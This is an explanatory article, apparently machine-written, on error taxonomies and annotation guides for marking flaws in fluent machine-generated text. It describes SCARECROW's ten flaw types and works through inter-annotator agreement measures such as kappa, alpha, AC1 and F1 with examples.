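# Error taxonomies as guides for annotating flaws in fluent generated text

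## Why fluent text needs an error guide

An error taxonomy is a fixed list of named flaw types, each with a definition and usually an example, for labeling flaws in a text. Researchers who build or test text-generating systems combine the list with marking rules and worked examples into an annotation guide, which they give to the readers who label the text, called annotators. Several well-known taxonomies for machine-written text date from 2021 and 2022, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent, mostly grammatical paragraphs whose claims were often wrong or muddled.

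### Marking a passage

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, gave each annotator a one-sentence prompt and a one-paragraph continuation, without revealing whether a person or a model had written the continuation. The annotator highlighted the smallest span of words that contained each problem, even if it was a single word. Researchers can later widen a narrow span to its whole sentence, but they cannot narrow a wide one. The annotator then picked one flaw type from a list of ten, rated the severity from 1 (almost no effect on quality) to 3 (very difficult to understand), and wrote down what was wrong. If the same words contained two problems, the annotator marked them twice.

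Take an invented case. The prompt is "The village library reopened on Saturday, two years after a flood forced it to close", and the continuation runs:

> Volunteers spent the spring drying some 4,000 books by hand. The library, which stayed open throughout the repairs, now has a lift and a larger reading room. Ellen still disliked the colour. Staff expect about 300 visitors a week, or roughly 1,500 a day.

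Every sentence is grammatical. An annotator with a guide might still make three marks:

| Span | Flaw type | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stayed open throughout" | contradiction | 2 | The prompt has the library closed for two years. |
| "Ellen" | incoherence | 2 | Nobody has introduced Ellen, and it is unclear what has the colour. |
| "1,500 a day" | arithmetic | 1 | A single day cannot bring more visitors than its week. |

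A second annotator might highlight the whole sentence about Ellen, or rate it 3, without having misread anything.

Guides vary in how much they require of annotators. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had annotators decide whether each sentence of a news summary was factual, and name the flaw type only if it was not. They had tried ratings of whole summaries in a pilot, but dropped them because annotators agreed less and the ratings did not show where the error was.

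### What one overall score leaves out

The usual alternative to an error guide is a single judgement, either a rating from 1 to 5 or a choice between two texts. Both are quick, but a choice only ranks the texts, and a rating of 3 doesn't show which sentence lowered the score. This loss of detail was tolerable while models still wrote broken sentences, because the faults were easy to see. Researchers also normally went no further. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues reviewed 71 papers that presented text-generating systems at three conferences between 2010 and 2020, and found an analysis of errors in five of them. They define an error as a countable instance of something that went wrong in the text, and a rating doesn't let anyone count those instances.

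Readers kept judging generated text by its surface even after it became fluent, which made its remaining errors easy to miss. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers (people paid for small tasks on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk) whether a person or a machine had written a passage, and why they thought so. For GPT-3, their guesses were no better than chance, and the reasons they gave help explain this result. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47 percent of the points concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25 percent concerned content. Workers also disagreed about whether formality or clear writing proved that the author was human or a machine. The mistakes left in fluent text tend to be wrong facts and contradictions of the context, which a skim for grammar will not catch.

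Asking about the right quality by name does not fully solve this problem. In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had three crowd workers rate the coherence of 100 long summaries from 1 to 5. The workers' agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.48 for short news summaries in a similar setup. Their ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the number of language errors (−0.34) than with the number of coherence errors (−0.26), though the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. More strikingly, abrupt jumps between scenes, a flaw that clearly separates the machine summaries from human ones, had almost no relation to the ratings.

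In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked, and a separate group mark which of ten kinds of error each text contained. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered them much less. Fewer than 1 percent of the texts contained grammar or spelling errors, so the raters had few such errors to penalise.

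A single yes-or-no verdict per text has its own weakness, since annotators may let good sentences offset a bad one. Under the usual rule for summaries, one unsupported sentence is enough to fail the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human verdicts in four widely used datasets follow that rule. If a summary has two good sentences scored 1 and one bad sentence scored 0, the minimum is 0, which is a fail, but the mean is 0.67, which feels like a pass. Five language models scored every sentence, and the paper compared the human verdicts with the minimum and the mean. In two datasets, the verdicts tracked the mean more closely whichever model did the scoring. In the other two, this held for only three of the five models, which is thin evidence on its own.

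The follow-up check is more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2 to 40 percent of the passed summaries, depending on the dataset. A human reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the source and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

Professional editors can notice the same flaws in a text and still disagree on the overall verdict. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) hired copy-editors to judge whether a text was "slop", meaning low-quality writing of the kind people associate with AI, and then to mark the offending spans. Between any two editors, 64 to 80 percent of the marked spans overlapped, but agreement on the overall verdict was close to chance. This comparison somewhat favors spans, because the overlap figure isn't corrected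 for chance and the editors gave their verdicts before they began marking. Still, unlike a verdict alone, marked spans give editors specific passages to discuss.

Newer models produce fewer flaws, but annotators still need an error guide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had models write long stories and counted the contradictions with an automatic checker. GPT-5 averaged 0.09 contradictions in a story of about 9,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37. Most concerned details or the order of events. In one story, a patient is Michael Johnson in the hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. The checker was a language model, so the counts omit any contradictions it missed.

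Summaries written by language models can still read well but be weak in content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found that annotators rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above human writers for coherence but below them for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports that clinical trial summaries written by three recent models averaged 2.29 out of 3 for factual accuracy, and that their numerical results were frequently imprecise or wrong.

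### With a source text and without one

What counts as a flaw depends on what annotators can check the text against. In open-ended generation, such as continuing a news story or writing a blog post, a model has many acceptable ways to go on, and annotators can check the result only against the prompt, the rest of the passage and general knowledge. With a summary, they can also check the source. A summary is factually consistent, or faithful, if the source supports everything in it. Pagnoni and colleagues call the source article the "world" for this purpose.

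A claim can be unsupported without being false. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen to run for mayor of London. One machine summary mentions the "2016" election. The year is correct but unsupported, because it appears nowhere in the article. The same summary calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is both unsupported and false, because no such politician exists.

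A report can also be supported by its source but wrong, as when it repeats a match record that lists one goal for a player who scored three.

Counting unsupported statements gives different results from counting false ones. When annotators in the study by Maynez and colleagues checked one-sentence summaries written by BBC journalists, they found unsupported material in 76.9 percent of them, about as often as in the models' summaries. The journalists had added background they knew, whereas what the 2020 models added from outside the article was wrong more than nine times in ten.

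Researchers disagree about how a guide should treat true statements that are not in the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept them if they improve the summary, while Pagnoni and colleagues count anything absent from the article as an error. A recent guide for texts generated from data, in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), has separate labels for "Incorrect Fact" and "Not Checkable". This seems safer, because readers of the results can merge the labels later but could not recover the distinction from a single label. How a guide treats true additions can even reverse a ranking. On one of the five datasets that Liu and colleagues used, human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, and recovered when outside knowledge also counted.

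Many papers call unsupported material "hallucination". Van Miltenburg and colleagues advise against the word because it describes a process inside the system, which nobody can establish from the text alone.

### Who does the marking, and what counts as correct

Studies usually contrast crowd workers with expert annotators, but "expert" has no settled meaning. Goyal and colleagues used three of their paper's own authors, who had published on summarization, while Shaib and colleagues used professional editors. The choice of annotators matters a good deal. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three groups judge whether the same 96 summaries of short stories were faithful. Mechanical Turk workers judged 97 percent faithful, freelancers hired through Upwork 64 percent, and the paper's own authors 45 percent.

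To say which group did better, researchers need a standard. Gold labels are the labels they treat as correct, typically the marks of experts, or the marks of several annotators after someone has settled the disagreements. Two measures then describe an annotator's work:

precision = correct marks ÷ all marks

recall = real flaws found ÷ all real flaws

Suppose the gold labels for the library passage are the three flaws in the table above. An annotator marks the contradiction, and also marks "4,000 books" because the number seems high for a village. One of the two marks is correct, so precision is 1/2. The annotator found one of the three flaws, so recall is 1/3. If the experts had missed the flaw involving Ellen, recall would be 1/2 for the same marks, because recall depends on how thoroughly the experts searched for flaws.

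Papers on annotation tend to lead with a different measure, inter-annotator agreement, which is how far people who label the same text independently give the same labels. Agreement does not measure detection. Two annotators who skim the library passage and mark nothing agree perfectly, but they have found none of its three flaws. If two careful annotators read it and one marks only the contradiction while the other marks only the arithmetic error, they agree on no mark, yet both marks are correct and together they have found two of the three flaws.

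Goyal and colleagues found that their three crowd workers mostly marked real errors but each missed many, so the researchers kept every mark that any worker had made instead of taking a majority vote. In a study by Subbiah and colleagues, three Upwork annotators judged summaries sentence by sentence and reached an agreement of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, but readers who approached the same summaries differently still found real errors that the three had missed.

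Agreement is convenient because anyone can compute it from the annotators' marks alone, whereas recall requires a list of the flaws actually in the text, so someone must find those flaws first.

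## How agreement on marked errors is calculated

Researchers choose among many formulas for agreement, and the same marks can score 0.88 on one and 0.25 on another. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 100-word passage and each mark 10 words as flawed, with 4 words marked by both. Most formulas count tokens, the small units into which software splits a text. Here each token is one word.

| | Ben marks | Ben does not mark | Total |
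|---|---|---|---|
| Ana marks | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Ana does not mark | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

### Raw agreement and corrections for chance

Raw agreement is the share of tokens on which both people made the same decision:

raw agreement = (4 + 84) ÷ 100 = 0.88

This looks high, but 84 of the 88 agreements are words that neither of them marked. Two people who each marked 10 words at random would also agree on most of the passage. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, survey the coefficients that correct for this. Most of them have the same form:

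coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Each coefficient is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached, divided by the most they could have reached. A negative score means they agreed less than expected by chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate this expected agreement.

Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own marking rate. If Ana and Ben each marked a tenth of the words at random, both would mark a given word with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it alone with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Expected agreement is therefore 0.82:

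Cohen's kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Fleiss' kappa works for any number of annotators. Its observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who agree on a token, averaged over all tokens. If two of three people mark a word, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the word scores 1/3. For expected agreement, it pools everyone's decisions into a single marking rate, p:

expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

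Ana and Ben mark at the same rate, so chance agreement is again 0.82 and Fleiss' kappa is also 0.33. The two kappas differ when annotators mark at different rates, but usually not by much. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, one person uses a label 30 times in 100 and the other 40 times. Kappa is 0.348 when calculated with their individual rates and 0.341 with the pooled rate.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

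alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Ana and Ben disagree on 12 words in 100, so observed disagreement is 0.12. Expected disagreement is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from all 200 (20 marks and 180 non-marks) differ, which is 2 × 20 × 180 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.181. Alpha is 1 − 0.12 ÷ 0.181, or about 0.34. Alpha differs slightly from kappa because its formula corrects for small samples, and the difference shrinks as the text gets longer.

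Alpha also allows for missing labels and degrees of disagreement. A researcher can, for instance, treat severity ratings of 1 and 3 as further apart than ratings of 1 and 2. But Artstein and Poesio note that different choices of distance yield different alphas for the same annotations.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance:

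expected agreement = 2p(1 − p)

Gwet reasons that agreement is due to chance only when at least one person is guessing, and that people guess on only some of the cases. The formula estimates how often they guess from how evenly the labels divide. That estimate, 4p(1 − p), is 1 when half the cases get the label and close to 0 when hardly any do. Halving it allows for the fact that a guess between two labels matches half the time. For Ana and Ben, expected agreement falls to 0.18:

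AC1 = (0.88 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.85

### Scores that leave out the unmarked words

Other measures depend only on the words that someone marked. For F1, a researcher treats Ana's marks as if they were gold labels, works out Ben's precision and recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. Swapping Ana and Ben gives the same result:

F1 = 2 × shared marks ÷ (Ana's marks + Ben's marks) = 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40

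Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard score, divides the shared marks by everything that either person marked:

intersection over union = 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25

For any two annotators, the Jaccard score equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so the two scores carry the same information on different scales. *ClaimPT* (2026), a collection of Portuguese news articles with marked claims, reports both, and agreement on the same claims is 0.50 by F1 and 34 percent by Jaccard. One study's F1 can therefore differ from another's Jaccard score even when their annotators agree equally well.

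Dou and colleagues introduced "two-agree", the share of marked tokens that at least two annotators marked. For Ana and Ben it is 25 percent, the same as intersection over union. With three or more annotators the two measures differ, and two-agree tends to rise as more people take part.

The usual argument for F1 over kappa is that kappa needs a fixed list of items, including those nobody marked, and free highlighting doesn't provide one. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, uses F1 for this reason. *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), an anonymization benchmark with marked personal identifiers, adds that two people would almost never choose the same span by chance, because a text contains so many possible spans.

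That holds for whole spans but less well for single words. If Ana and Ben each marked 10 words at random, they would share one on average and score 0.10, so 0.10 is the chance baseline for their score of 0.40. Kappa over words has its own weakness, since it counts a ten-word span as ten decisions when the annotator made only one.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes gamma, a measure of agreement that works directly on spans. The calculation finds the best pairing between two people's spans, then adds up how far the paired spans differ in position and flaw type. It allows for chance agreement, and spans that nearly match get partial credit. Perfect agreement scores 1, and there is no lower limit.

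Gamma is undefined when either person marks no errors, even though marking none is correct for a text without errors. Kasner and colleagues therefore score those texts separately, as 1 ÷ (1 + the other person's number of marks). The score is 1 if neither person marks anything, and 1/2 if one marks nothing and the other marks one error.

### Why rare flaws pull the scores apart

In the table below, Ana and Ben always disagree on 12 words out of 100, so raw agreement stays the same while the number of words they mark changes.

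| | 50 marks each, 44 shared | 10 marks each, 4 shared | 6 marks each, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Two-agree | 79% | 25% | 0% |

When half the words are marked, the chance-corrected coefficients are equal. As marks become rarer, kappa and alpha fall while AC1 rises. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) call this effect prevalence, and in *The Kappa Statistic* they warned researchers who label text about it. If 95 percent of items belong to one category, two people who label at random in those proportions agree on 90.5 percent of them, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is worse than chance.

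Artstein and Poesio derive a version of kappa for two people who mark equally often, and it makes the behaviour easier to follow:

kappa = 4/10 − 6/90 = 0.40 − 0.07 = 0.33

The first fraction is the share of the words Ana marked that Ben also marked. The second is the share of the words Ana left unmarked that Ben marked. When flaws are rare, the second fraction is tiny and kappa is close to F1.

Fleiss' kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, and researchers dispute whether this is a defect. In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both say yes for 118 people and they split on the other 7, so they agree 94 percent of the time. But Scott's pi, the two-person form of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this a paradox that needs fixing.

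Artstein and Poesio think the low score is justified. When one category is very common, people who give every item that label without looking will also agree, so the test is whether they agree on the rare category. Gwet's two raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait, which was the rare category.

Artstein and Poesio have the better case for marking flaws, because the rare label is the one being studied. In the last column of the table, Ana and Ben agree on no flawed words, yet their AC1 is 0.86, mostly because of the words both left unmarked. The "slop" study by Shaib and colleagues reports both kappa and AC1, which give quite different impressions.

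The name of a coefficient can be misleading. Goyal and colleagues noticed that the figures Dou and colleagues call alpha were not corrected for chance, and got an average of 0.14 when they recalculated it themselves.

### The unit behind the number

The scores also depend on what the researchers count. Ana and Ben could each have marked one ten-word span, with the two spans overlapping by four words. Or they could each have marked five two-word spans, with two of Ana's matching two of Ben's exactly and the rest not overlapping.

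| | One long span each | Five short spans each |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa over words | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| F1 over words | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F1 over spans, exact match | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| F1 over spans, any overlap | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The word-level scores are the same in both cases. If Ana and Ben each marked one long span, they may well have noticed the same problem and highlighted different parts of it. Agreement by sentence is perfect if both spans lie in the same sentence. If they each marked five short spans, they found mostly different things. In both cases, they agree if the only question is whether the document contains a flaw.

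An agreement score means little unless the reader knows what unit it was calculated on. *BAIT* has a kappa of 0.53 for whether an article contains a given kind of trigger and an F1 of 0.50 for which words make up the trigger. These scores come from different formulas applied to different questions, so their similarity doesn't show that annotators agreed equally well on both.

The usual cutoffs do not solve this problem, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". Many researchers in computational linguistics accept agreement values above 0.8 as good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. This convention comes from content analysis, where people sort texts into categories.

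In *Reporting Scores and Agreement for Error Annotation Tasks*, Popović and Belz (2022) found no common practice for reporting agreement among researchers who mark errors in machine translations. In 2014, Lommel and colleagues calculated kappa word by word and got low values. Their agreement by sentence was much better, because annotators often found the same type of error in a sentence but highlighted different words. In 2018, Klubička and colleagues got higher kappas than Lommel's group and attributed the difference to calculating them by sentence rather than by word. Other groups calculated alpha from the number of errors each person marked. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues grouped severity-weighted scores into intervals and compared those, but did not specify exactly how they calculated the agreement.

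Popović and Belz then tested how scoring affects agreement by comparing alpha on the raw number of marked words with alpha on that number as a percentage of the text's length. Their data were English film and product reviews that three systems had translated into Croatian. Fourteen people marked the translations, with four people assigned to each text. In one task they highlighted words that changed the meaning of the original, and in another, words that were hard to understand.

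Dividing the error count by text length lowered alpha from 0.705 to 0.567 for meaning and from 0.659 to 0.496 for comprehension. This was partly because annotators inserted a tag wherever the translation had left something out, and each tag made the text one word longer. In one sentence, all four annotators marked two errors, but one of the fourth annotator's errors was an omission tag. The first three therefore scored 2 words in 5, or 40 percent, and the fourth scored 2 in 6, or 33 percent.

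A third option, the share of all errors that belong to one type, did even worse for many types. If two people mark the same mistranslation and one of them also marks a faulty verb, mistranslations make up 100 percent of one person's errors and 50 percent of the other's. This measure can also overstate agreement, because someone who marks twice as many errors as a colleague, in the same proportions, appears to agree perfectly.

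Popović and Belz recommend calculating agreement from raw counts. This is sound when a study will report only counts, but a count doesn't show which words an annotator marked. In one of their examples, two annotators marked the two words of a film's title and a third marked two words at the other end of the sentence, so all three have a count of two. Ana and Ben's counts match too, at ten each. Popović and Belz also report the overlap in the marked words, which was about 60 percent for meaning and 57 percent for comprehension. A study needs a figure of this kind to show that annotators found the same errors.

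### Four sources of disagreement

Two annotators' marks can differ because they drew the span differently, gave the same flaw different names, or set different thresholds for what counts as a flaw, or because one of them missed the flaw. An agreement score combines all four causes, but researchers can partly separate them by calculating agreement in more than one way.

The effect of span boundaries on agreement is the easiest to isolate. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators marked the arguments in contributions to a French public consultation. For the same annotations, their F1 was 0.72 when spans had to overlap by half and 0.42 when they had to match exactly. Goyal and colleagues also got higher agreement on some flaw types after they widened overlapping spans to cover the same words.

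Studies make different judgements about how much leeway to allow when matching spans. *CondRelBench* (2026), a benchmark on relations that hold only under stated conditions, required an intersection over union of 0.5 between annotators, but lowered the threshold to 0.3 when scoring automatic extraction from medical abstracts and Reddit posts, whose spans are longer and messier. *ClaimPT* allowed differences of up to four characters.

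Calculating F1 twice, as Kasner and colleagues do, reveals disagreement about flaw types. Their "hard" F1 counts an overlap only if both people chose the same type, while their "soft" F1 ignores the type. If Ana calls two of the four shared words a contradiction and Ben calls them incoherent, their soft F1 stays at 0.40 and their hard F1 drops to 0.20. Popović and Belz report agreement for some 25 error types, but their data cannot show this kind of disagreement because one person assigned all the types after the others had finished marking.

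Some annotators are stricter than others. In the comprehension task that Popović and Belz studied, the four sets of marks covered between 3,380 and 5,487 words. Even if the largest set included every word in the smallest, only 62 percent of the words marked in either set would be in both. Goyal and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale. Their workers differed over how much explanation an event or object needed before a lack of explanation counted as a flaw.

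When one annotator marks a flaw and another does not, no formula can show whether the second missed it or noticed it and thought it too minor to mark. To find out, someone has to show that annotator the words in question. The distinction matters for the guide because a clearer rule could bring the two annotators' thresholds for marking together, but would not by itself make anyone read more attentively.

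### How missed flaws alone lower agreement

Suppose each person independently finds a share r of the real flaws and marks nothing else. Two people both find r² of the flaws, and at least one of them finds 2r − r². Of the flaws that either marked, the share that both marked is:

r² ÷ (2r − r²) = r ÷ (2 − r)

If each person finds 30 percent of the flaws, the share of marked flaws that both people marked is 0.3 ÷ 1.7, or 18 percent. Their F1 is 0.30, the same as r. Both scores are poor by the usual standards, even though every mark is correct. Each annotator would have to find two thirds of the flaws before half of the marked flaws were marked by both.

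Adding people quickly raises the share of flaws found. If each person independently has a 70 percent chance of missing a given flaw, the chance that all ten people in a group miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so together they find about 97 percent of the flaws.

| Annotators, each finding 30% | Two-agree | Flaws found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 51% |
| 3 | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% |

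Two-agree rises from 18 to 88 percent across the rows, even though the annotators in every row are equally good. Goyal and colleagues had three annotators per text, compared with ten for Dou and colleagues, so they expected much lower two-agree figures.

Different patterns of marking can produce the same F1, so a score of 0.30 is not evidence that annotators are accurate but overlook many errors. If a passage had three flawed words, and Ana and Ben each marked all three plus seven sound words that the other did not mark, they would also score 0.30, although both would have perfect recall and most of their marks would be false.

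Independence is a strong assumption too, and it fails most obviously because some flaws are easier to see than others. If half the flaws are obvious, so that each person finds 60 percent of them, and nobody notices the other half, each person still finds 30 percent overall. Two people now share 43 percent of what either marks, compared with 18 percent if all flaws were equally easy to find, but ten people together find only 50 percent of the flaws, compared with 97 percent. Real annotation probably lies somewhere between these two cases. Goyal and colleagues' workers missed many flaws but reliably caught characters who appeared without introduction.

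Annotators also share blind spots when they have learned from the same examples or colleagues. Artstein and Poesio compare them to witnesses whose shared prejudice leads them to agree on a false account. They add that labels annotators have discussed with each other are useless for measuring whether others could reproduce the result. Long-term collaborators who work separately may still agree because they know the purpose of the research rather than because the written instructions are clear.

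The assumption that annotators mark only real flaws can be badly wrong. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 marks made by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test and were looking for errors in short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts. The researchers judged 49 marks correct, 17 assigned to the wrong flaw type, 31 wrong altogether, and 11 partly correct or impossible to decide. Keeping every mark from ten such annotators would bring in many real flaws, but also the false alarms of all ten.

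## Flaw types for open-ended text: SCARECROW

Dou and colleagues designed the SCARECROW error taxonomy for people with no background in language technology. Ordinary readers are the audience for generated news stories and blog posts, so the researchers wanted to count the flaws these readers can recognize.

The researchers drew up SCARECROW's first list of error types from linguistic analysis and errors they had seen in generated text, then refined it over several pilot rounds. In these pilots, 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs, where an annotation is one person's full set of marks on one paragraph. The workers had no fixed set of labels, so they could report problems that the researchers had not yet named. The final list had to be simple enough to learn in one or two hours.

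### The ten types

| Group | Type | What the annotator marks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and Usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words | "the positive emoticons in cats", where the writer needed "emotions" |
| | Redundant | A repeated word, phrase or idea | "poor service or service that is bad" |
| | Off-Prompt | Text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it | The prompt reports record growth in China, and the text has the economy shrinking by 10 percent |
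| | Self-Contradiction | Text that contradicts another part of the continuation | A mall will furlough hundreds of workers but has no plans to cut anyone's hours |
| | Incoherent | Confusing text that fits none of the types above | A husband draws a map of cheese toast on a piece of toast |
| Factual errors | Bad Math | Mistakes in arithmetic or in converting units or currencies | An account with 500,000 followers loses half of them, "some 4,000" |
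| | Encyclopedic | A claim the annotator knows to be false | "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" |
| | Commonsense | A breach of basic understanding of the world | Nearly 100,000 astronauts live and work above the South Pole |
| Reader issues | Needs Google | A claim the annotator would have to look up | A named doctor runs a named mental health foundation |
| | Technical Jargon | Words that require expertise | "photovoltaic" |

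Reader issues are not errors. They mark places where a reader would need outside help to understand or check the text.

Some definitions mainly separate similar types. Text that contradicts the prompt is Off-Prompt, while text that contradicts another part of the continuation is Self-Contradiction. Redundant covers repetition but not other padding. Incoherent is a last resort, and Dou and colleagues suspect that without it annotators would mark the worst paragraphs with every other type. They kept grammar as a single type because large models already made few grammatical mistakes.

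In the passage about the village library, "stayed open throughout" would be Off-Prompt because it contradicts the closure, which only the prompt mentions. "Ellen" would be Incoherent, and "1,500 a day" would be Bad Math. An annotator who doubted the "4,000 books" could correctly mark them as Needs Google even if the number were true.

The boundaries between types are less clear in practice. The training material explains that the cheese toast example is incoherent partly because nobody would draw a map on toast, but that could also make it a Commonsense error. One of the Commonsense examples, a claim that being thin does not solve obesity, could be read as a contradiction. Dou and colleagues did not want their definitions to stop people from describing what was wrong, and they encourage other researchers to merge types or use the three broad groups instead.

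### Training and marking

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received $40 to take a qualification test that also trained them. For each flaw type, they read a description and examples, marked a span in an exercise, and took a quiz on naming the type of spans the researchers had already marked. They then annotated a whole paragraph with the real tool. To pass, they needed 90 points out of 100, and the researchers also inspected the trial annotation. Such a test can raise quality by teaching people or by selecting those who were already good at the task.

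In the paid work, workers followed the steps shown earlier for the library passage. They selected a span, chose its type, rated its severity and gave a reason. The tool extended each selection to whole words. For a Redundant or Self-Contradiction mark, workers also highlighted the earlier words that the span repeated or contradicted, which makes the mark much easier for others to check.

The training included an example of each severity level. Calling a man named Paul "she" rates 1, because the slip hardly matters. Writing "emoticons" for "emotions" rates 2, because the error is obvious but a reader can guess the meaning. A garbled poster advertisement that follows a prompt about people's image on social media rates 3.

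Workers gave short reasons for marking repetition, such as "This was already stated." Their reasons for Commonsense errors were longer because they had to spell out the knowledge that the text violated. One worker wrote, "It doesn't seem logical that a Sicilian restaurant would have Chinese take-out." Another reader might find that unusual but possible, and would need the written reason to understand the objection.

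Ten workers annotated each of about 1,300 paragraphs, producing about 13,000 annotations and more than 41,000 marked spans, or roughly three per annotation. They earned $3.50 per annotation and took a median of about three and a half minutes. Each paragraph continued the first sentence of a news article from January 2020. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so the model could not have memorized the articles. The pandemic also did not yet dominate the news that month.

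The four models that wrote continuations were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Grover (the same size as GPT-2 XL but trained on news) and GPT-3. The human-written paragraphs came from the articles themselves.

### One annotator against nine

To estimate how much one worker catches, Dou and colleagues calculated each worker's word-level precision and recall for each error type against the pooled marks of the other workers on the same paragraph. The table shows these figures alongside the reported agreement for the eight error types.

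| Type | Precision | Recall | Reported alpha | Two-agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Prompt | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Redundant | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 38% |
| Needs Google | 0.78 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Bad Math | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 30% |
| Incoherent | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 49% |
| Technical Jargon | 0.61 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Self-Contradiction | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 26% |
| Grammar and Usage | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 30% |
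| Encyclopedic | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Commonsense | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 20% |

Dou and colleagues describe a single annotator as having high precision and low recall. When one worker marked words as Incoherent, at least one of the other nine had usually done the same, but that worker had marked only 15 percent of the words that the others called Incoherent. The description also fits Off-Prompt and Redundant well, but not Encyclopedic, where nobody else used that label for 78 percent of the words a worker marked.

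The gold labels are other workers' marks, so neither column measures how well people find real flaws. The pooled marks of nine people include all their false alarms and overlong spans, so a careful worker who avoided both would score low on recall. Precision is higher because each mark has nine chances to match.

The pilots had shown that whether a worker noticed an error depended on how severe and how clear it was, so the researchers assigned ten people to each paragraph and pooled their marks. Pooling works reasonably well for comparing models. In one test, the researchers repeatedly drew 50 paragraphs from a set of more than 200 by GPT-3 and counted the marks of each type. The standard deviation of the count was 9 percent of the average for Needs Google, 14 percent for Off-Prompt, 29 percent for Encyclopedic and 45 percent for Bad Math. Fifty paragraphs are therefore enough to compare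 models on the common error types but not on the rare ones.

The pooled marks also changed as expected when the researchers varied how GPT-3 chose its words. More random word choice should produce text that strays further from the prompt and repeats less, and it led to more Off-Prompt marks and fewer Redundant ones. Because workers did not know the settings, this is good evidence that these two types measure what their names suggest.

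However, pooling cannot correct a mistake that most annotators tend to make. Annotators marked about as many errors in GPT-3's paragraphs, generated with the best settings, as in the journalists' paragraphs. One of the researchers then reread 160 of the marked errors, ten for each of the eight error types in each set of texts. After setting aside stray links and advertisements in the news articles and weighting the types by how often they occurred, Dou and colleagues estimated that 48 percent of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9 percent on human text. With equal numbers of marks, GPT-3's text would contain about five times as many real errors.

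The estimate is rough, because it comes from one person's reading of ten marks per type. But even if it were far off, most of the marks on human text would still be unjustified. People who look for errors in good writing evidently report some anyway, and ten people report more than one person does. This matters more for today's models than it did for GPT-3, because false alarms make up a larger share of the marks when a text has few real errors.

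### The reported agreement and its recalculation

Dou and colleagues reported an alpha above 0.6 for every error type after dropping the mildest grammar errors. With those included, alpha for Grammar and Usage was 0.56. Some of the types with the highest alphas have very low two-agree rates. Encyclopedic has an alpha of 0.98, but of the words that anyone marked as Encyclopedic, a second annotator gave the same label to only 12 percent.

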